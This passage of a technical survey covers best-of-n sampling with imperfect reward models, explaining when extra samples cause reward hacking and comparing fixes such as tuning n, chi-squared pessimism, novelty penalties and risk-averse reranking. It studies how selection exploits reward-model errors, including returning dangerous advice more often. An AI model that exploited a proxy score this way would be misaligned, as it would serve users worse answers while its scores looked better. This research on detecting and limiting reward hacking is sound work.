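The value is 41% for one draw, 63% for three, 29% for 25 and 87% for 200. The curve rises, falls and rises again, although every condition of the theorem holds. The proof relies on a classical result about how many times an average can change sign, but it applies that result to a function that changes with n.

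Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold. It uses a plot of the average true reward at each percentile of the proxy score. The curve of best-of-n's average true reward against n can have no more turning points than this plot. If the plot rises to one peak and then falls, so does the best-of-n curve, and Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion is right in that case.

In their proof, after n draws, one more matters only if it beats the current winner. The user then gains or loses the difference in true reward between the old and new winners' score percentiles. This jump crosses a given percentile u with probability uⁿ·(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n+1). Going from 9 draws to 10 is therefore most likely to cross the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 is most likely to cross the 99th. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until n is near 100.

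Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true reward can change as more samples are drawn, and they tell them apart by the slope of true reward at the lowest and highest scores. This test misclassifies their own example, where the slope is zero at the lowest scores and negative at the highest. Their table classes that pattern as immediate decline, but true reward more than triples before it falls. Yano and colleagues give a better test for answers that are either right or wrong. Accuracy rises from one draw to two exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Whether accuracy eventually rises or falls depends on whether correct or wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

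| Shape as n grows | Correct answers usually outscore wrong ones | Answers that dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Yes | Correct |
| Reward hacking: rise, then fall | Yes | Wrong |
| "Reward grokking": fall, then rise | No | Correct |
| Immediate decline | No | Wrong |

Developers usually grade reward models on how often they rank pairs of responses correctly, but this measure can miss errors among the highest-scoring responses.

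### What happened in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first built a proxy reward model with a known fault. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy gave the same scores except at the top of the scale, where they reversed it so that better summaries got lower scores. In different runs, the reversed part covered the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%.

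True reward rose and then fell as n increased. When only the top 5% of the reward scale was reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached around 50. At that n, ordinary best-of-n returns a summary from the reversed part of the scale 92% of the time. An error in a small part of the scale is therefore enough for more draws to lower true reward, but the error was introduced deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real reward models have such errors.

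In the second experiment, the proxy reward models' faults arose from training. A Pythia model (a small open language model) with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues then trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs labelled by that reward model. For each dataset size, they trained proxies with clean labels and with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. They repeated every run with four random seeds and tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

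Reward hacking sometimes appeared with clean labels, but it was stronger with noisy ones and more apparent with less training data. With some proxies, the answers got worse from the first extra draw. With others, true reward fell or stayed flat at low and middling n and then rose. Where true reward peaked, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that softening the choice helps most when the proxy is poor.

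These proxies were tiny, and larger reward models do better. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks from PPE, a public collection of responses with known correctness, using up to 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses scoring in the top eighth were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at two draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at 32 draws. One of them, Nemotron-340B, was far larger than the rest, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

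Using an imperfect score therefore does not always lead to reward hacking, at least at these values of n. However, a test with 32 responses per prompt cannot show that 256 is safe, because the result with 256 depends on high scores that rarely occur in the test.

### Why the proxy score cannot show the peak

Drawing another sample can never lower the highest score, so the average winning score keeps rising with n even if the answers are getting worse. A developer who tracks only that average will never see a reason to stop adding samples.

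The shape of the score distribution is also a poor guide to when to limit n. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a case where the limit helps gets a higher risk rating than one where it does not, so guessing would score 0.5. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355. Two measures that need correctness labels did much better, with an AUC of 0.983 for comparing the top scores with known correctness and 0.972 for ordinary pairwise accuracy.

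Yano and colleagues offer a stopping rule that uses only the scores. For each query, it fits two bell curves to the scores so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. After at least 32 draws, it stops if the other curve is wider and, by the formula for n*, wrong answers have caught up. On problems where accuracy declined with n, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer draws. On the rest, it did not raise accuracy. If the wrong answers form the higher-scoring group, the rule mistakes them for the correct ones, and this error can't be detected from the scores.

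### Finding the peak with a sample of true rewards

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n, needs a one-off sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every query. The method converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. Writing r(u) for the true reward at percentile u, that condition is

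∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The middle factor is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly moves probability from the lower percentiles to the higher ones, and at the peak the gain and the loss cancel. In the example with u¹²·(1 − u), the solution is n ≈ 12.49, which rounds to 12.

For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and solves for λ instead. The right λ is the point where favouring the higher-scoring candidates in a set more strongly stops raising true reward on average. Khalaf and colleagues report that this version is harder to solve reliably. If the proxy is misleading throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which returns an ordinary draw.

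HedgeTune relies on its equation having only one solution. In the example with correct answers in two separate bands, the equation has two, one between 3 and 4 draws and one near 25, and the second is close to the worst possible choice. A safer approach is to calculate the average true reward at every n of interest and look at the whole curve. This takes no extra data, because a set of 256 scored responses to a prompt contains many smaller groups, and the winners of groups of size n show how that n would have done, for any n up to 256.

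Gui and colleagues chose a limit of this kind on half of the PPE data and tested it on the other half. On the six combinations with a faulty top, it raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, almost the same gain as a soft selection rule achieved. The average gain over all 65 combinations was under one point.

### Estimating the peak from logs

Many companies do not have true rewards for hundreds of responses to each prompt. A car manufacturer that uses another company's model as an in-car assistant may have only logs containing one response per prompt and the driver's feedback on it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from such logs how well best-of-n would do at each n.

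The usual way to evaluate a new system from an old system's logs is to reweight the logged outcomes. If the new system would give a response three times as often as the old one, that response's outcome counts three times. Calculating this ratio normally requires the probability of the whole response under both systems. A service that returns only text does not provide those probabilities, and for long responses they are so small that estimates of the ratio become unstable.

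This problem is avoidable for best-of-n. When no scores tie, the ratio is n·u^(n−1), the density from the previous section, which depends only on the response's percentile u. The company can estimate that percentile by drawing extra responses to the same prompt, scoring them and counting how many the logged response beats. It needs no feedback on the extra responses, and it can use the same set for every n. Schweisthal and colleagues also give a version of the ratio for repeated responses.

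A simple estimator, BoN-IPW, multiplies each logged outcome by its ratio and averages the results. The fuller method, BoN-DR, adds a model that predicts outcomes. It averages the winner's predicted outcome over all groups of n from the extra responses, then adds a correction equal to the ratio times the difference between the logged outcome and its prediction. This correction cancels the prediction error on average, and it is small when the predictions are good, which makes the estimate less noisy. In a simulation with a faulty predictor and n = 256, predictions alone were off by 0.369 on a scale from 0 to 1, while BoN-DR was off by 0.003.

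Large n remains difficult because a few logged responses that happen to rank near the top carry nearly all the weight. A response that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8 for n = 8 but only 0.08 for n = 64. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 3,973 logged prompts had an effective sample size of only about 25 at n = 256.

Choosing the n with the highest estimate is risky when the estimates are this noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a rule that computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement at each n, picks the n with the highest bound, and stays with a single draw if no bound is positive. They compared this rule with always using 256 draws, for several language models and two reward models, Skywork and the weaker OASST. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to a single draw, in percentage points, with the share of 100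 runs in which the rule chose an n that did harm in brackets.

| Reward model and language model | Always best-of-256 | Cautious rule with BoN-DR | Cautious rule with BoN-IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +20.57 (0%) | +16.17 (0%) |
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +3.98 (0%) | +3.25 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.05 (12%) | +0.01 (0%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.19 (14%) | 0.00 (1%) |

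The same reward model helped the Gemma model and hurt the Qwen model, so a good n for one language model may be bad for another. For Qwen with OASST, the best choice was not to rerank. Picking the highest BoN-DR estimate without the cautious rule did harm in 73% of runs.

BoN-DR, the more sophisticated estimator, was less safe than BoN-IPW because its confidence intervals are too narrow at large n. For Qwen with OASST at 256 draws, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time, so the cautious rule sometimes accepted an improvement that wasn't real. BoN-IPW's wider intervals prevented nearly all of these mistakes but also made the rule reject real gains. With the better Skywork reward model, the rule improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.23 points using BoN-DR and by only 0.38 using BoN-IPW.

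## Selection rules that distrust extreme scores

HedgeTune limits reward hacking by choosing a smaller n, but this also loses any good responses that further draws would have found. The alternative is to keep drawing and change the selection rule so that a very high score counts for less when there is reason to doubt it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. They lower each option's estimated value in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, then choose the option with the highest adjusted value. The rules below differ mainly in what they count as a reason to doubt a score.

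### What best-of-n can guarantee

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* judges a selection rule by its regret. This is the average true reward of some better model, called the comparator, minus the average true reward of the responses that the rule returns. The comparator need not exist. It stands for the behaviour one hopes to get out of the reference model. With true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

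C/n + ε·√n

C measures coverage. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the comparator's responses. If 10% of the reference model's answers are correct and the comparator gives only those, in the same proportions, every ratio is 10, so C = 10. C is larger when good responses are rarer. The term C/n is the loss from not having drawn a good enough response, and it shrinks as n grows.

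ε is the reward model's typical error, the square root of its average squared error on ordinary draws. A reward model that is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0, has an ε of 0.01. The term ε·√n is the cost of trusting it. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average squared error among selected responses is at most n·ε², and the typical error is at most the square root of that.

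With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound changes with n as follows:

| n | C/n | ε·√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near 160 draws. By 10,000 draws it is at least 1, the maximum regret on this scale, so it guarantees nothing. Because constants were dropped, the numbers indicate the shape of the curve but not actual losses.

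A better proof could not remove the growing term. For example, a reward model might overrate one response in 1,000 by 0.32, enough to rank those responses above all the others. Its ε would still be 0.01, but best-of-1,000 would return an overrated response 63% of the time. More generally, the paper proves that for any n above a small minimum, there are cases in which best-of-n has a regret of about ε·√n.

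For any choice of n, best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3) in some cases, even when coverage is good. No selection rule can guarantee a regret below about √C·ε, but this limit is lower than what best-of-n achieves. In the example, the limit is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for best-of-n at its best n. The relative gap widens as reward models improve, since making the errors eight times smaller divides the general limit by eight but the best-of-n guarantee only by four.

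Best-of-n does reach the limit, up to a logarithm, if coverage is good by a stricter measure, which is the largest single ratio rather than the average, C. The largest ratio can be much higher than C. If the comparator gives some response 0.1% of the time and the reference model gives it once in a million draws, that response has a ratio of 1,000 but adds only 1 to C. The two measures are equal in the example above, where every correct answer has a ratio of 10. So for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to the best possible rule.

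### A penalty that tracks the possible error

For other tasks, the paper offers a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution π that maximises

average proxy reward − η · χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses drawn from π_ref. It squares the ratio, while the KL divergence takes its logarithm, so the χ² divergence rises much faster when a rare response becomes many times more likely.

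This penalty limits the damage from reward-model errors, even when the developer does not know which responses the model has misjudged. If the model's typical error on ordinary draws is ε, its average error on draws from π is at most ε·√(1 + 2χ²).

The best distribution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (score − b)/η)

Here b is a baseline, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below b get no weight, and above b the weight rises linearly with the score. Under the KL penalty the weight rises exponentially, so a single response with an inflated score can get nearly all the probability.

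The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the b at which the average weight of the n responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through a set of draws one at a time and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by W, the largest weight any response could have. The theory uses fresh draws for this step, while the experiments reused the first set.
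4. Return the first accepted response. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary draw.

Steps 3 and 4 are a classical technique called rejection sampling. In the houseplant example from the first section, the four scores were 0.2, −0.5, 1.6 and 1.1. With η = 0.25, the baseline is 0.85 and the weights are 0, 0, 3 and 1, so repeated acceptance tests on these four responses would return the good advice 75% of the time and the rambling answer 25% of the time. If a length-biased reward model instead scored the rambling answer 1.8, best-of-n would always return it. The χ² rule's baseline would rise to 1.2, and it would still return the good advice 40% of the time. When the scores are right, however, the χ² rule sometimes passes over the best response.

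A larger n cannot weaken the guarantee because n no longer controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. The average weight is 1, so the procedure accepts about one draw in W, and it stops at the first acceptance. Increasing n only makes it less likely that the search ends with nothing accepted and makes the estimate of b more accurate. The distribution of the returned response converges to π as n grows. In best-of-n, by contrast, n determines both how many responses are searched and how heavily the selection relies on the scores.

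Once n is above roughly 1/η, times a logarithm, the regret is at most about

√C·ε + η·C + ε²/η

Setting η = ε/√C makes the three terms equal and reaches the general limit, up to a constant. In the running example, η is about 0.003, the sum is 0.09, and the rule needs about 320 draws, not counting the logarithm, which is about twice as many as best-of-n uses at its best n. If true reward starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as n grows, but not below that level.

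Rejection sampling with the tilted distribution's exponential weights would need far more draws. With a top score of 1 and η = 0.1, it needs about 22,000, while the χ² rule needs on the order of 10. According to the paper, the tilted distribution can also miss the general limit whatever the value of η.

The best value of η depends on C and ε, which developers seldom know, so in practice they still have to choose η through trials on labelled data.

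The experiments used questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong, with up to 20,000 responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single response for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The first number in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second is for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
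| OASST | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draw on two of the three tasks, and the χ² rule avoided nearly all of that loss. With Llama-RM, there was nothing to gain from the rule. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

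The comparison also favours the χ² rule, because each of its entries uses the best η found, while best-of-n was fixed at 8,192 draws. Sriraman and Block, one of whom also worked on InferenceTimePessimism, say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n was mostly either more accurate in these experiments or needed fewer draws. The theory predicts a close result, because tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal on right-or-wrong tasks like these.

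### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the χ² rule is too conservative because it holds back all rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Its own method, caution, gives each response a separate penalty.

The idea comes from game-playing agents that explore by curiosity. Such an agent trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed network. The predictions are accurate for familiar situations and poor for new ones, so the prediction error measures novelty, and the agent earns a bonus for seeking out novel situations. Caution uses the same prediction error as a penalty.

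The fixed network is the first part of the reward model itself, up to some chosen layer. Its output is a list of numbers, or features, that summarise the response. A small second network learns to predict these features from ordinary responses by the language model. This training needs prompts but no labels. When a new response arrives, the system computes

cautious score = proxy reward − w · (prediction error)²

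and returns the response with the highest cautious score. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the response, and the two can run in parallel.

Yu, Wu and Block tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the harder MATH-500 problems and the varied reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard differed from its training data. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

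| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score peaked higher than the reward model alone and lost only 1.5 points by 512 draws, while the reward model alone lost nearly 8. On the other two tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it. An uninformative score would select at random, and accuracy would stay level as n grew. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy instead fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, which means that OASST's highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers.

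The penalty alone selects the response with the most predictable features, regardless of its score. So on these two tasks, most of the benefit came from ignoring an unreliable score and picking a typical answer. This may work well for puzzles with one correct answer, where garbled or eccentric responses are usually wrong. It would be a poor way to choose a poem, and it would penalize a correct proof that took an unusual route.

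Prediction error is a much better warning when it is measured on the features that the reward model uses to form its scores. In a separate GSM8K test, Yu and colleagues varied the weight given to the penalty. Accuracy at 512 draws was 71.2% with the reward model alone, 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight, and 79.8% with the penalty alone. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, as the original curiosity method does, the best result was 74.9%.

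They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of a response's features. The advantage grows at least as fast as √(log n), and the gap to the best available response becomes negligible relative to that response's reward. The proof needs strong assumptions about the networks involved, so it shows that the idea can work but doesn't guarantee that it will with a real reward model.

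### Staying close to the other candidates

A rule can also judge how typical a response is without training anything, by comparing it with the other candidates. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the response with the highest value of

proxy reward + η · average similarity to the n candidates

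A language-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. The rule is best-of-n when η = 0, but when η is very large the reward no longer affects the choice and the rule picks the candidate most similar to the others, which translation researchers call minimum Bayes risk decoding.

The more obvious KL penalty, as in RLHF, is a poor measure of how unusual a response's meaning is when the rule returns one definite response. The KL divergence is then just the negative logarithm of that response's probability, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different outcomes. The values are also large enough to outweigh any difference in reward, ranging from 627 to 5,870 for 128 answers to a question about Broadway actors. Longer texts nearly always have lower probabilities, so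 the penalty mostly favors short answers.

Jinnai and colleagues tested their rule on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used a stronger reward model, Eurus, in place of the true reward. The rule beat both best-of-n and the most-central choice in most settings. The best η ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the task and the reward model, but about ten labelled examples were enough to find a good value.

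They list computing time as a drawback, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of n. With cosine similarity, these pairwise comparisons are unnecessary, because comparing each response once with the average of all the embeddings, each first scaled to the same length, gives the same result.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain why a penalty of this kind should help. They consider an opponent who can change the proxy scores after seeing the selection rule. The opponent must change the scores of similar responses by similar amounts, and is penalised for changes that would also lower the scores of ordinary draws. Maximising the average reward minus the distance penalty is then the same as maximising the average reward under the opponent's worst changes. The proof covers a version of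 the rule that may choose its response at random, while the rule above is deterministic. They also did not check whether the errors of real reward models stay within the opponent's limits.

In their measurements, the similarity rule helped most where the reward model was close to useless, as caution did on BIG-Bench Hard. They drew 128 responses per prompt and counted how often each rule's choice beat the best-of-n choice according to Eurus, with ties as half. On AlpacaFarm, the similarity rule won between 49.0% and 50.7% of the time with five different reward models, so it did about as well as best-of-n. On the harmlessness prompts, it won 62.2% of the time with the reward model SHP-Large and 57.1% with SHP-XL. The scores of those two models had rank correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with Eurus there, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. With SHP-Large, even a single random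 draw beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time. A developer who could see that a reward model was this poor would do better to replace it.

The equivalent rule with a KL penalty did no better than best-of-n, and it won only 13.9% of the time in one setting, with η at 0.0001, the smallest value tested. A third rule subtracts η divided by the response's length, which discourages only very short answers. It won between 49.9% and 54.8% of the time, about as often as the similarity rule. Part of this success may come from the judge, Eurus, which is itself a reward model and could share the common bias towards longer answers.

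### Setting the caution prompt by prompt

All these rules use one setting for every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the setting to how the highest scores for each prompt are distributed, selecting more cautiously when many responses score near the top of the scale.

For scores between 0 and 1, Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 5, 40% of the responses score above 0.99. If κ = 0.5, only one in 10,000 does. They call the first case heavy-tailed, whereas in the previous section heavy tails meant that the reward model occasionally made enormous errors. To estimate κ, the method takes roughly the top √n scores and the next score below them. It divides that next score's distance from 1 by each top score's distance from 1, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. This is the Hill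 estimator.

The estimate then sets a number α between 1 and 2, and the method picks a response at random with weights

(1 + (α − 1)·score/η)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is linear in the score. With η = 0.1, a response scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 when α is close to 1, about 2.9 times when α = 1.5, and 1.8 times when α = 2. Hsu and colleagues choose the scale so that the median prompt has α = 1.5.

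They weigh the gain from selecting high scores against the possible error. When high scores are rare, only steep weights pick them out, and the distribution does not move far enough for errors to matter much. When high scores are common, steep weights add little reward and increase exposure to error.

Best-of-Tails presents its cautious end, α = 2, as equivalent to InferenceTimePessimism, but its formula leaves out the baseline b, which makes it much more cautious. Suppose half of all responses score 0.9 and half score 0.5, with η = 0.1. InferenceTimePessimism sets b at 0.7 and always returns a response that scores 0.9, while the Best-of-Tails formula with α = 2 returns one only 62.5% of the time.

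In tests with up to 1,024 draws on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, the true reward from best-of-n and soft best-of-n rose and then fell, while the reward from the fixed χ² rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak reward than the χ² rule and did not decline afterwards. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

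A deeper limitation is that κ comes from the scores alone. Many scores near the maximum may mean that the prompt is easy and most answers are right, or that the reward model has a flaw that inflates many answers' scores. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict where limiting n would help, but their predictions were worse than guessing. Best-of-Tails uses a different statistic and makes a softer adjustment, but it uses no additional information about which high scores are wrong.

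### Average reward or win rate

The case against plain best-of-n is based on average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure win rate against an ordinary draw, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by that measure.

They also describe the reward model's quality differently. Let δ be the chance that it puts two ordinary draws in the wrong order, where a tie in only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. This fits best-of-n better than squared error does, because multiplying every score by 100 changes the squared error but not the selection. A low value of one measure doesn't guarantee a low value of the other. If many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can change their order, so that ε is close to zero while δ is large.

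For coverage, they use the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's, written E_M. If the comparator gives only the best 10% of responses, each is ten times as likely as before. E₁₀ is then zero, and E₅ is 0.5, because half of the comparator's probability lies above a cap of five. Dropping logarithms again, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most about

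n·δ + E_n

They prove that no rule that works by sampling and scoring can guarantee less than the smallest value of M·δ + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with the right n therefore matches the best possible guarantee up to a logarithm, using about as few draws as any rule could. A similar bound holds when the opponent differs from the reference model, but the error term grows with the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities.

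These guarantees are weak for the reward models people actually use. If a reward model misorders 17% of pairs, the bound n·δ exceeds 1 at six draws, and it is then uninformative because a win rate cannot fall short by more than 1. The theorem shows that no other rule has a better worst case, but it cannot explain why best-of-64 often works well with such scores.

The term n·δ still grows with n, so reward hacking remains possible. To stop it, Sriraman and Block penalise E_M in place of χ². The solution is the quantilizer from the second section, a random pick from the top 1/M of responses by score. With M = 16, the system picks from the top 4 of 64 draws or the top 64 of 1,024. The shortfall is at most about

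E_M + M·δ + 1/n

In this guarantee, n appears only in a term that shrinks as n grows, so extra draws cannot weaken it. But if bad responses fill the top sixteenth of the scores, the rule will return them however many responses it draws. M also needs tuning, just as n does for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever a decline at large n is not a concern.

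They further prove that the χ² rule can be worse than theirs on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best possible η. As an invented example, suppose that 999 in 1,000 responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining one has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The reward model misorders a random pair only 0.2% of the time.

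Picking at random from the top 10% gives a 94% win rate against an ordinary draw, and best-of-10 gives 90%. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so the faulty response gains no more from a score of 1 than it would from 0.011. The χ² rule also uses the size of the scores, so if η is small enough to favour the top tenth of the ordinary responses, the faulty one takes 95% of the probability. If η is large, the rule's choice is close to an ordinary draw. No value of η gives a win rate above about 56%.

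In the same example, the χ² rule loses almost no average true reward, because no response is worth more than 0.01 above any other. Both sets of theorems can therefore hold. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* assumes that the size of a reward is meaningful and that the reward model gets it nearly right on average, and it guarantees a small loss in that reward. Sriraman and Block assume only that the order is nearly right, and they guarantee few lost comparisons. Block, a co-author of both papers and of the work on caution, says in a 2026 talk, *When Best-of-N is Worse*, that the "seemingly contradictory conclusions can all be correct", depending on how one measures success.

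When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers conclude that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. Most of the experiments on the χ² rule and on caution used such tasks, so they cannot show which rule is better for open-ended answers.

The choice of measure matters most when some responses are far worse than others. Suppose the faulty response in the example is dangerous advice, with a true reward of −100 instead of 0. It was already at the bottom of the true ranking, so δ is still 0.2% and best-of-10 still wins 90% of its comparisons. But best-of-10 returns the dangerous advice 1% of the time, ten times as often as the reference model does, and its average true reward is about −1, versus −0.1 for an ordinary draw. Sriraman and Block prove that when rewards are unbounded, the loss in average true reward can be arbitrarily large even if few pairs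 are misordered, whichever selection rule the system uses.

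## Risk budgets: choosing answers that raters agree on

The rules in the previous section guard against reward models that misjudge how good a response is on average. But even when the average is accurate, some people may dislike the response. Suppose four raters mark two responses out of 10. Response A gets 9, 9, 9 and 3, and response B gets a 7 from everyone. Selecting on the average returns A, by 7.5 to 7. A developer might still prefer B, because nobody dislikes it.

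In *DARC* (Disagreement-Aware Alignment via Risk-Constrained Decoding), Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reranking rules that can make this choice. The rules need several ratings of each candidate, or proxy scores, and they lower a candidate's score when its ratings are spread out. One rule sets a risk budget, which is an upper limit on disagreement about the selected response.

### Two reasons to doubt an average

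With only four ratings, A's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the average over all users could easily be below 7. If 400 raters split in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.13, but a quarter of them would still dislike A. More ratings reduce uncertainty about the average, but they don't remove disagreement, so someone still has to decide how much each person's rating should count.

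Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of responses. After excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then looked for causes by hand, allowing more than one per case. Different preferences about length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in a response to 14% and 24%.

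A standard reward model's scores don't show whether raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of whom a reward model can harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour those answers, slightly helping most customers but badly hurting the students who needed the grant.

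A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ, no method can always recover even the order of the answers' average ratings from comparisons alone. A rule that weighs one person's strong dislike against other people's mild preferences therefore needs numerical ratings from raters who use the scale in roughly the same way.

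### An average that gives low ratings extra weight

DARC's main measure is the entropic value:

V = −(1/β) · log( average of e^(−β·rating) )

The risk-aversion parameter β sets how much extra weight low ratings get. For A with β = 0.5, each 9 contributes e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and the 3 contributes e^(−1.5), or 0.223, which is 20 times as much. The average of the four is 0.064, so A's entropic value V is −log(0.064)/0.5 = 5.49. V equals the ordinary average when all raters agree, so B has a V of 7 and is chosen over A.

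With β = 0.1, A's entropic value is 7.13 and A is chosen. The two responses tie when β is about 0.13. V approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero and falls towards the lowest rating as β grows.

The risk premium is the gap between the ordinary average and V. For A, it is 2.01 when β = 0.5 and 0.37 when β = 0.1. For B, it is zero at any β.

Economists who study inequality use the same formula, which they call the Kolm-Pollak equally-distributed equivalent. It is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version for distances to place supermarkets so that the average trip is short and few people live very far from a shop.

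This reading suggests choosing β by asking what unanimous rating would be as good as ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 3. An answer of 5.5 means a β of about 0.5, and an answer of 7.1 means about 0.1. There is no agreed value. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* recommends the Kolm-Pollak index for judging pollution rules but calls for research into a suitable range for this parameter. Zou and colleagues suggest trying several values on held-out data. The value also depends on the rating scale, so a developer who changes from marks out of 10 to marks out of 100 has to divide β by ten.

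When β is small, a simpler formula comes close:

V ≈ average − (β/2) · variance

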